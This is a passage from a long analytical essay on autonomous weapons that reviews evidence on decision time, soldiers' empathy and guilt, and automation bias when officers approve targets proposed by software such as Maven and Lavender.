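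American military deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. We can't tell from these figures how many deaths the restrictions caused, because there were far more troops, many of them were moving into Taliban-controlled areas, and roadside bombs caused a large share of the deaths. The restraint may even have saved some soldiers. In 2010 the political scientist Luke Condra and colleagues estimated that an average incident in which international forces caused two civilian casualties led to about six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. If that is right, a patrol that takes a risk to spare a family may protect later patrols, though this doesn't help soldiers who are already pinned down. There is no good estimate of how many soldiers died because they waited.

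### Experiments with deadlines

Laboratory experiments can vary the time people have to decide while keeping everything else the same. Most involve only seconds, so they apply more to the sentry at the checkpoint than to a strike cell.

In a 2002 study of racial bias, the psychologist Joshua Correll and colleagues had students play a simple video game in which they had to shoot armed men and spare men holding things like phones or wallets. Forty students had 850 milliseconds to respond to each picture, and 44 in a second experiment had 630. With the longer limit, bias mainly affected how quickly students responded, while with the shorter one it affected whom they wrongly shot or spared. The extra 220 milliseconds seem to have given people time to correct a mistaken first impression, though the samples were small and the groups came from separate experiments.

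What people already believe can affect their decisions more than an extra moment to think. The criminologist Paul Taylor tested 306 police officers in a firearms simulator, where a man suddenly pulled a phone from his pocket. Of the officers told nothing in advance about what he was carrying, 28 per cent shot him. When the dispatcher had mentioned a gun, 62 per cent did, compared with 6 per cent when the dispatcher had mentioned a phone. The officers all saw the same movement for the same length of time and differed only in what they had heard beforehand, much like the crews of the Vincennes and the Sides.

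The evidence on moral choices is weaker. In 2011 Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig gave people dilemmas in which they could save several lives by harming someone. In the hardest dilemmas, people who had eight seconds to answer were less willing to cause the harm than people who had to think for longer. If that effect were reliable, deliberation might make soldiers more willing to accept civilian deaths for a larger goal, which is not the effect Heyns intended. But in 2016 Gustav Tinghög and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on such judgements in experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States.

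In a well-known 2012 paper, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people gave more money to a common pool when they had to decide within ten seconds. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the paper's studies and published the results together in 2017. When they counted everyone, people under time pressure gave 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, whereas in the original data they had given 8.6 points more. But about two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the laboratories left out everyone who hadn't kept to the time limits, as the 2012 paper had, people under time pressure gave about 10 points more. Probably people who answer quickly differ from people who don't, and the time pressure itself had no effect on how much people gave.

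A little more time probably prevents some mistakes in very fast decisions about what someone is holding. There is no comparable evidence that more time makes people's moral choices better or worse. None of these experiments put anyone in danger or asked them to decide whether to kill a real person, and none lasted close to eight hours.

### Attacks that never happened

The apparent effect on generosity came from leaving people out of the count, and a similar omission limits what we can learn about deliberation from investigations. Military inquiries usually begin after someone has died, so they tend to miss cases where deliberation prevented a death, such as when a drone crew watch a suspicious car for six hours, realise that the driver is delivering bread, and don't fire.

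Suppose that crews consider 200 attacks after long observation. They call off 50, of which 40 would have killed civilians, and carry out 150, of which five kill civilians by mistake. The public record would then include the five mistakes but not the 40 cases in which watching saved civilians. In this invented example, deliberation prevented 40 of the 45 attacks that would have killed civilians, but someone who read only the inquiries could conclude that it was useless.

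The Vincennes report mentions, only as background, two encounters in which neither crew fired and which would otherwise be easy to miss. The day before Vincennes shot down the airliner, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14. In June, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft that was landing at Dubai. It turned out to be a British Airways flight, which answered, changed course as instructed, and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

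Counting such cases properly would be difficult. A crew who hold their fire may never learn whether the man was a farmer, and if he was a bomber, calling off the attack may have led to deaths elsewhere. Clouds or a lack of fuel also prevent some attacks, and those cases shouldn't be credited to deliberation. The American military has at least recognised the need for such records. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010) describes a page its writers set up on a classified network where staff could collect information about "specific incidents or near-incidents".

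## Do people who kill feel empathy and guilt, and does it restrain them?

A soldier who decides not to shoot leaves even less of a record than a drone crew who call off a strike. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American journalist and Army historian S. L. A. Marshall nevertheless claimed that no more than a fifth of the men in any American infantry unit in combat in the Second World War, and generally as few as 15 per cent, had ever fired at the enemy. *American Heritage* calls this an astonishing assertion. Marshall thought that an ordinary, healthy man has an inner resistance to killing and will avoid it if he can.

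Dave Grossman, a former Army officer who had taught psychology at West Point, built a theory on Marshall's figures in *On Killing* (1995). He argued that people are born with a resistance to killing one another and that the Army learned to overcome it by training recruits to fire quickly at man-shaped targets that popped up and fell when hit. His evidence was that the share of soldiers who fired had supposedly risen to 55 per cent in Korea and at least 90 per cent in Vietnam.

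### Marshall's missing figures

Marshall said his figures came from interviewing groups of soldiers soon after a battle. In *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) published the recollections of Frank Brennan, a lieutenant who escorted Marshall to several such interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall sat in a sandbag bunker with about half a dozen tired enlisted men, asked what they had seen and done, and jotted down a few cryptic notes. Brennan thought this worked very well for reconstructing a battle. But Marshall didn't ask every man whether he had fired, and the subject mostly came up in passing. An Army captain who had accompanied him in Europe could not remember him asking about it.

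Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, but researchers have found only a few, and his papers contain no statistical analysis. Chambers concludes that the famous figure "was probably a guess". The military historian Roger Spiller had already argued in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) that Marshall had probably never collected the data systematically. The Canadian historian Engen (2008) considers Grossman's reliance on Marshall a serious shortcoming. Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had filled in during the war, and found little sign that their men had failed to fire. Some officers complained that their men fired too much.

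The missing notebooks leave us without a reliable figure for how many men fired, though they don't show that nearly everyone did. Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. A man may not fire because he can't see anyone, because he is afraid of giving away his position, or because his rifle doesn't work. The first time Brennan tried to fire in Korea, his carbine jammed. And a man who does fire may be aiming over everyone's head. Marshall's ratio lumps together all the men who didn't fire, whether or not conscience played a part.

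Without a trustworthy figure for the Second World War, we also can't say that firing rates rose sixfold by Vietnam, so Grossman loses his main evidence that training overcame an inborn resistance to killing. But if he was right, the Army removed most of that resistance within about twenty-five years, and the soldiers whom autonomous weapons might replace today have been trained to fire. So whether Marshall's numbers are true or false, they give little support to critics of these weapons who appeal to a natural reluctance to kill.

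### What soldiers in Iraq said about civilians

Reluctance to harm civilians also differs from reluctance to kill enemy soldiers, and it matters more to the argument about wrongful deaths. Wilson quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that combatants should always feel "deep inhibitions" about attacking non-combatants. In August and September 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) asked troops in Iraq about this, the first time the annual survey had covered battlefield ethics.

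Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported that only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. In the same survey, 17 per cent in each service agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, according to the advocacy group Human Rights First. Jelinek (2007), in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, reported for the Associated Press that more than 40 per cent supported torture if it would save a comrade's life.

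The survey also covered what the troops had done. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (2011), a *Lancet* article by Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, who were Army doctors and psychologists, gives the soldiers' answers for 2006 and 2007.

| Soldiers' answers | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants in their presence | 37% | 34% |
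| Damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% |

The published figures don't entirely agree. Officials said in 2007 that 10 per cent of the troops had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily, which looks low because 13 per cent of soldiers admitted to the property damage alone. The Associated Press reported that a little more than half of soldiers would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian, but the later table gives 44 per cent. On either figure, about half of soldiers did not say they would.

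Major General Gale Pollock, the acting Army surgeon general, told reporters that troops who had hostile thoughts were not acting on them, and credited good leadership. But some troops in her own survey had said they did act on them. She had better evidence for another claim, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, that soldiers with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants.

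Soldiers had little reason to confess anonymously to things they hadn't done, so the figures for mistreatment may well be too low. They also don't represent the whole Army, because officials chose the units that had seen the most combat and local leaders picked the men. The Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), the report on the next survey, acknowledges that nobody had validated the ethics questions and that the link between attitudes and behaviour is quite weak. A soldier who rejects "dignity and respect" on a form may still behave decently on duty. The conduct questions in the table cover nothing more severe than hitting and kicking, so they don't show who would have killed a civilian.

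The link with anger seems to support Heller's view that in combat the harm from stress and anger far outweighs any good that compassion does, but heavy fighting might cause both the anger and the mistreatment. For example, suppose that 700 of 1,000 soldiers in a dangerous district are angry, and that 20 per cent of the angry soldiers and 20 per cent of the calm ones mistreat civilians. In a quiet district, 200 of 1,000 soldiers are angry, and 4 per cent of each group mistreat civilians. Across both districts, 148 of the 900 angry soldiers (about 16 per cent) have mistreated civilians, compared with 92 of the 1,100 calm ones (about 8 per cent), so anger appears to double the risk even though it has no effect in either district.

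The Army's data show a similar pattern for mental illness. In 2007, soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress were about twice as likely to report damaging property, even after the analysts adjusted for time spent off base. But when Warner and colleagues adjusted for soldiers' combat exposure, PTSD no longer predicted misconduct, while combat exposure predicted it strongly. That result concerns PTSD, so anger might still have a separate effect.

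Warner and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training could help. Commanders in one brigade led roughly hour-long discussions of scenes from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, in which soldiers rage at villagers or have to decide whether a child is a fighter. Before the training, 54 of 397 soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily. Three months after the training, 21 of 421 said they had done so in the previous three months. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent.

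The improvement may have had other causes. There was no untrained brigade for comparison, and the soldiers had just learned which answers their commanders wanted. The second survey also came about eleven months into a fifteen-month tour, and the Surgeon General's office had found that misconduct tends to fall in the last four months. Still, the size of the change suggests that leaders' expectations may affect how soldiers treat civilians at least as much as soldiers' feelings about civilians do.

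### Drone crews and the people they watch

Soldiers in Iraq often feared for their lives when they met civilians. Drone crews are in no danger, may follow one man for weeks, and see what their missile does to him. If watching people makes it harder to kill them, the effect should be visible among drone crews.

Philip Alston, who held the UN post before Heyns, feared the opposite. In 2010 he warned that operators who kill through screens from thousands of miles away might develop a "PlayStation" mentality. In *Wired for War* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer had quoted a young airman who compared the work to a video game and admitted that it could get a little bloodthirsty. Neither Alston's warning nor one airman's remark shows that this attitude is common among operators.

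In 2014 the Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues reported on a survey of 1,084 American drone operators, of whom 4.3 per cent had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. Chappelle's team compared this with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment. But operators' medical records showed PTSD in fewer than 1 per cent. Perhaps some operators avoid doctors because they can lose their flying status if they are diagnosed.

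In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Each year, about 25 in every 1,000 drone pilots received a new mental health diagnosis or counselling, compared with about 16 in every 1,000 of the other pilots. The difference almost disappeared when Otto and Webber allowed for age, length of service, deployments and earlier mental health problems. Their study covered only pilots, not the sensor operators and analysts who also spend their shifts looking at the target.

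These results don't support the popular idea that drone crews suffer more than soldiers on the ground. They also don't support the idea that killing means nothing to crews, because PTSD is a poor measure of guilt, as Shay noticed among Vietnam veterans. Crews can also be miserable for reasons unrelated to killing. In another of Chappelle's surveys, they mostly blamed their stress on staff shortages, extra duties, changing shifts and long hours.

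Chappelle and colleagues later asked 141 analysts and officers involved in remote combat directly about killing. Three-quarters reported grief, remorse or sadness, and many said that these feelings had lasted a month or more, according to a 2018 article by the journalist Eyal Press in *The New York Times Magazine*. This suggests that most crews do not have a PlayStation mentality. But people can feel grief without guilt, and some may feel sad about a strike they would gladly order again.

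Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer, interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members for research published in 2015, and found that many took killing very seriously even though they had never been in danger. Peter Lee, a British academic and former Royal Air Force chaplain, talked to British Reaper crews for his book *Reaper Force* (2018). Some had spent days watching a man play with his children before they killed him, had then watched his family collect the body, and remembered these scenes long afterwards.

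So a long watch can give a crew more to grieve over. It is less clear whether it increases their empathy before they fire, since nobody has randomly assigned crews to watch a man for different lengths of time and then measured how they felt about him. What they see presumably matters as much as how long they watch. Seeing a man bathe his daughter may soften a crew member towards him in a way that seeing him bury a bomb may not.

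A 1971 experiment is consistent with this. The psychologists Daniel Perlman and Stuart Oskamp repeatedly showed students photographs of strangers. Seeing a person more often raised the students' opinion of him if the photographs showed him in a favourable or neutral setting, but not in an unfavourable one. The crews in Uruzgan and Kabul had decided early on that the people they were watching were enemies, so watching them for longer probably didn't improve the crews' opinion of them.

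Even when empathy develops, it may not stop anyone from firing. The anthropologists Neta Bar and Eyal Ben-Ari interviewed Israeli snipers, who also see the person they are about to kill, and reported in 2005 that some shot targets they recognised as fellow human beings. They described killing as both pleasurable and disturbing. Lee's interviewees had taken part in strikes too. We can learn from interviews like these how people who killed felt about it, but little about people whose feelings led them to refuse or to leave the job.

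A person may also feel alarm only when it is too late to stop a strike. Brandon Bryant, a former drone sensor operator, told *GQ* in 2013 that after a missile had been fired at a house in Afghanistan, and just before it hit, he saw a small figure run round the corner. He thought it was a child. Someone reviewing the video told him it was a dog, but he never believed that. The account rests on one man's memory of a few seconds of infrared video.

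The evidence about what killing does to people afterwards is stronger, though it comes from soldiers on the ground. In 2010 the psychologist Shira Maguen and colleagues reported on 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. Killing predicted symptoms of PTSD, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems, even when the researchers allowed for how much combat the soldiers had experienced. This suggests that killing itself adds to the distress of being shot at. Maguen's team did not measure how much of the extra distress was guilt.

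### Toy guns and real shocks

Researchers can measure how people react in the laboratory when they hurt someone or pretend to. In 2012, Fiery Cushman and colleagues published a study of a little over a hundred people. One group performed five violent acts that they knew were harmless, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched the experimenter do these things, and a third made similar nonviolent movements that took about the same physical effort.

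Cushman's team measured how much people's blood vessels tightened, as they do under threat or stress, and found the strongest reaction in those who performed pretend violence. Nobody was hurt, and watching the violence had less effect, so the reaction can't just have been sympathy for a victim. People seem to dislike the act of harming itself. In another part of the research, people whose blood vessels tightened more were also less willing to approve of harming one person to save others.

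This is better evidence for a natural aversion to killing than anything in Marshall. It is also evidence that an aversion may do little to restrain people, because the participants felt it and still pulled the trigger, which was reasonable since the gun was a toy. If the aversion depends partly on the movement itself, a person who stabs someone will feel it more than a person who presses a button or draws a box on a map. The aversion might then be weak in a drone crew, and weaker still in an officer who launches an autonomous weapon.

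Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the early 1960s are the best-known test of whether contact with a victim changes what people do. Milgram told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Each version involved 40 male volunteers. When they could only hear the victim pounding on the wall from another room, 65 per cent went up to the highest shock. That fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room, and to 30 per cent when they had to hold his hand down on a metal plate.

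Many of the men who obeyed in Milgram's experiments were sweating, trembling or begging the experimenter to stop as they pressed the switch. Yet bringing the victim closer cut obedience by more than half, so something about his presence did restrain people. It may have been empathy, or the embarrassment of hurting a man who could look back at them, as a drone pilot's target can't. Later researchers found that some volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, which makes the exact percentages less reliable.

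Emilie Caspar and colleagues have since studied how orders affect people who give real shocks. In an experiment published in 2020, they paired forty volunteers. One of each pair lay in a brain scanner and watched the other's hand on a screen. The person in the scanner could press a button that earned them five euro cents and gave the hand a mildly painful shock, or another button that did nothing. In some rounds they chose freely, and in others the experimenter told them which button to press.

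The volunteers knew the shocks were equally strong throughout, yet they rated them as less painful for the victim when they had been following orders. Under orders, brain areas that usually respond to other people's pain were also less active, as was a pattern of activity that earlier research had linked to guilt. The volunteers also said they felt less responsible. Brain scans can't show directly that someone feels guilty, and giving someone a painful shock on the hand for five cents is very different from launching a missile. But the scans, the pain ratings and the volunteers' own reports are all consistent with people feeling less empathy and guilt when they follow orders.

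Soldiers nearly always act under orders of some kind, so this result casts doubt on the idea that empathy protects the people they aim at. Training may matter, though. In another 2020 study, Caspar and colleagues gave a similar task to members of the Belgian military. Working in a strict hierarchy seemed to weaken people's sense of being the author of their actions, even when they were free to choose, but trained officers showed a stronger sense of it. The study compared different people at one time, so we can't be sure that training made the difference. The armed forces may promote people who already take responsibility. A machine's recommendation may or may not have the same numbing effect as an order.

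Experiments also support Paul Bloom's criticism that empathy is biased. In 2010 Grit Hein and colleagues had sixteen male football fans watch a supporter of their own team or of a rival team receive painful shocks. Areas of the fans' brains associated with pain responded more strongly to the fellow supporter. Fans who showed a stronger response to him were also more willing to take some of his shocks themselves. The sample was tiny, but if supporting a rival team can make that much difference, wearing an enemy uniform or speaking an unfamiliar language could easily make more.

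### Before the act and after it

Many people who kill do feel empathy or guilt. Chappelle's analysts, Milgram's trembling volunteers and Maguen's veterans can't all have been pretending. We don't have a good estimate of how common guilt is, because most studies measured something related to it, such as grief, PTSD or the tightening of blood vessels. The same people can also feel pleasure or anger, and the Iraq surveys show that many soldiers had little sympathy for civilians in the first place.

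Most of what we know about real killing concerns how people feel afterwards, because that is when researchers can talk to them. Cushman's experiment shows that an aversion can arise during the act, but its participants used a toy gun. Evidence that soldiers anticipate guilt before they fire comes mostly from memoirs like those Walzer collected.

It is harder still to show that the feelings change what people do. One case is unusually informative because the killers had permission to refuse. On 13 July 1942 Major Wilhelm Trapp told the roughly 500 men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 that they had orders to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of Józefów, in Poland. In tears, he offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. *Ordinary Men* (1992), by the historian Christopher Browning, reconstructs the day from the policemen's later testimony. About a dozen men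 stepped forward, he writes, and more dropped out after the shooting began. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot managed to avoid it. The others killed about 1,500 people.

Many of the policemen were badly shaken that evening and drank heavily, but the battalion went on killing, and the men found it easier over time. In response to the men's distress, Trapp's superiors gave much of the shooting in later operations to auxiliaries from other countries, and the policemen mostly rounded people up and guarded them.

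Feelings therefore restrain some people, especially when the victim is close and refusing is easy. But distress after one killing doesn't reliably prevent the next. It may even make the next encounter more dangerous, if Maguen is right that killing leaves soldiers angrier and Pollock is right that angry soldiers mistreat more civilians. None of these studies followed soldiers from one mission to the next to see whether those who felt guilty became more careful.

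The men who stepped forward at Józefów shot nobody that day. Their refusal didn't save the people of the town, because Trapp still had more than enough men who would shoot.

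## What happens to judgement and guilt when a machine proposes the target?

The policemen at Józefów knew what Trapp was asking them to do, and some refused. An officer who approves targets proposed by software can also refuse, but he may see only a picture with a box around part of it and a button marked "accept". If he presses the button every time, a person has approved each attack, but perhaps nobody has weighed the reasons for it or thought about who would die.

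This is a problem for both Asaro and Heller. Asaro proposes that accurate software should advise a crew, but this preserves human judgement only if the crew think about the advice. Heller can reply that a person who just confirms a machine's proposals adds only the appearance of control. But he relies on people thinking carefully before they launch an autonomous weapon, and officers who approve a list of targets without much thought may be just as careless when they choose a valley and a two-hour period for the weapon to operate in.

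Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. How much harm it does in targeting depends on how long people take, what they can see, and how often the machine is wrong.

### Forty-five seconds, or twenty

Schwarz and Renic cite a figure of 80 targets an hour for Project Maven. It comes from the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who reported it in 2024 as an Army targeting officer's estimate for the Maven Smart System, the project's main software, which Palantir largely built. Without the software, he could sign off on 30 an hour, or one every two minutes instead of one every 45 seconds.

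The estimate was of a maximum, and it doesn't tell us how long anyone took before a real strike. Approving a target also isn't the same as ordering an attack. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied the exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. She describes soldiers identifying possible targets, narrowing them to lawful ones and asking their superiors to approve a strike. So other people may consider the target after the 45 seconds, though they may also assume that the first officer has checked it. According to GZERO Media (2026), the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision.

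Army leaders hoped to go faster, and Probasco reports a goal of 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. The corps's targeting cell had about 20 people. If a cell of that size shared the work equally, with one person per target, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to check every target, each would have 36 seconds.

Press accounts of Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza, give a shorter time. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had used Lavender to list as many as 37,000 Palestinians to kill. One of his sources, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that early in the war people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

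The Israeli army denies this. It says the software's data are only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to The Guardian, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and said analysts must examine each target individually. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and the army has not published approval records that could settle the matter.

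If the sources are right, the number of targets doesn't fully explain the haste. One Lavender user said he did dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, sixty targets would take only twenty minutes, and in four hours he could have spent four minutes on each. Abraham reported that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. An officer in that position may rush because his superiors have told him he doesn't need to take longer.

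### What he can check in that time

In 45 seconds an officer can tell from a clear picture whether a truck is a rocket launcher or a seed drill. He can also glance at a map for a nearby school, if the software shows one. He can't watch the farmhouse long enough to learn who lives there, ask a patrol what they have seen, or find out when somebody last updated the map. In 20 seconds he can confirm perhaps one simple fact.

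A short check may be enough if a mistake would be obvious. A reviewer can recognise a launcher by sight, but can't tell from a man's face whether he belongs to an armed group. Forty-five seconds spent checking a tank in an open field may therefore protect better against mistakes than five minutes spent checking a name that software has picked out of surveillance data.

Checking only that the target is a man, which software could do by itself, catches few mistakes. Abraham reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Suppose it marks 1,000 people, including 100 by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women. An officer who removes the women leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent.

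The display also affects what an officer can notice. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, interviewed Manson about the first tests of Maven in Somalia. The people adapting the software had to choose whether to mark a person on the video with a box or a blob, and a blob could cover whatever he had on his shoulder. An operator looking at a blob might be unable to tell a weapon from a farm tool, however long he looked.

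### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the largest known use of Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. Klare's (2026) *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

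These totals don't show that anyone rushed. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 342 a day. Giving each target ten minutes of one officer's attention would take 57 hours a day, or about seven eight-hour shifts, which a large headquarters could easily manage. The first day's 1,000 targets would need about 21 shifts, but planners had probably prepared many of them before the war.

But Manson told GZERO Media that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Reviewing 5,000 targets for ten minutes each would occupy more than a hundred officers for a full eight-hour day. Manson thinks the process already moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify what they approve. She describes an artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept,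 accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target.

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. He cites a preliminary assessment by US Central Command that intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. He also says the school had been placed on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".

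Both explanations could be partly right. If a person failed to update the map, software using that map would repeat the mistake, and an officer who checked the software's proposal against the same map would find that the two matched. As in the Kabul strike, he would have needed independent evidence, such as a recent photograph of the playground.

### A robot that was guessing

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission to test how readily people give up their own judgement when a machine disagrees. In each of twelve rounds, volunteers saw eight pictures for 650 milliseconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the volunteer answered again and then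 decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded the volunteers that mistakes could mean killing children. The robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but nobody told them that its advice was random.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
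| Changed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, almost everyone kept their answer and most became more confident. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time when a talking, humanlike robot disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine displayed its answer in a text box. So armies probably can't prevent this deference just by making the software look less like a person.

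Changing one's mind could be reasonable, since someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should usually give way to an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. In the second experiment the volunteers rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Their mistake was to believe this without any evidence, and they never found out which answers had been correct. Officers often don't find out either, because a man recorded as a dead fighter is seldom investigated again.

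The volunteers remained somewhat reluctant to kill. They were less likely to change their minds if they had first identified civilians than if they had identified enemies. But in the first experiment, people who changed their identification were no more confident afterwards, at about 48 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of them presumably fired at a place they had first thought was full of civilians, while still doubting that the robot was right.

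The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military identification. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show that people defer to machines more than to a colleague.

### Cadets, advisers and a little knowledge

A later study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), included that comparison. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 of them with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. Each cadet then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would save every civilian but kill about six million people, while sacrificing all the civilians would kill about four million.

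The adviser first recommended minimizing total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and the robot adviser was almost exactly as persuasive as the human one. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again, but only about half of the 30 returned exactly to their original answers.

Some cadets wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, yet cadets advised by a robot changed their minds as often as those advised by a person. Perhaps the advice only reminded them of something they thought important, which is what good advice should do. The recommendations always came in the same order, and no group answered repeatedly without advice, so we can't tell how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway.

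If machines are no more persuasive than people, they are worrying partly because one program may give the same bad advice to every headquarters in an army, whereas a bad human adviser misleads only one.

People's trust in AI advice also depends on their experience with AI. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. According to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, published by the U.S. Army, instructors are developing standard eight-hour training for Maven's operators. We can't tell from the experiment whether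 eight hours will make them careful or just familiar enough with the system to trust it too much.

Soldiers don't defer to every machine. Special operators in Somalia found the first version of Maven useless and disconnected it, according to Lawfare. They could see it failing, as its labels flickered on and off and marked nearly everything. A program that is nearly always right is harder to supervise because its reviewer gets used to agreeing.

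Experiments on visual search suggest how large this effect might be. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 16 per cent of the tools when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. If officers missed a machine's mistakes at the same rates, they would let through 16 of the 100 mistakes in 1,000 targets proposed by a program that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. With a program that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, they would let through three of the ten. The officers would miss a larger share of the better program's mistakes, but fewer mistakes would get through, which supports Heller's view that the quality of the machine may matter more than the person watching it.

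### "The machine did it coldly"

Deference could also change how people feel about the deaths. In an experiment published in 2025 by Adriana Salatino, Emilie Caspar and colleagues, military cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and civilians might be harmed. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases.

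The cadets said they felt less responsible when they worked with either AI. But in the morally difficult cases, they scored higher on an indirect measure of how strongly people experience an action as their own. Perhaps a hard choice makes people feel more involved, even while having an adviser gives them something else to blame. A recommendation that people are free to reject may weaken their sense of responsibility much as orders did in Caspar's earlier work.

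People who feel less responsible usually feel less guilty too, but the two feelings are distinct. An intelligence officer who had used Lavender told The Guardian that everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that he trusted a statistical procedure more than a grieving soldier. He said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier."

Arkin could take the officer's remark as support, because a grieving soldier might well choose targets out of revenge. Renic and Schwarz could take it as an admission that the software removed a feeling that ought to have made killing difficult. One officer's remark can't settle which effect was larger. But the machine only proposed the names. It didn't remove his grief or anger, and an angry man may find it easier to approve a name he didn't have to choose.

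If Alexander is right that operators will feel responsible for what autonomous weapons do, an officer who approves targets has even more reason to feel responsible, since he could have prevented the deaths by pressing "reject". But an officer who approves several hundred targets in a shift may not remember any of them a week later. If he then learns that one of the vehicles was a farm machine, he will know that he is partly to blame but may not remember deciding to approve it, so he can't easily learn from his guilt how to judge better.

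### What armies do with the time they save

Supporters of targeting software argue that it gives people more time for judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer in March 2026 that people used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. CSIS, which reports his remark, says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but it gives no error rates from before and after Maven's introduction.

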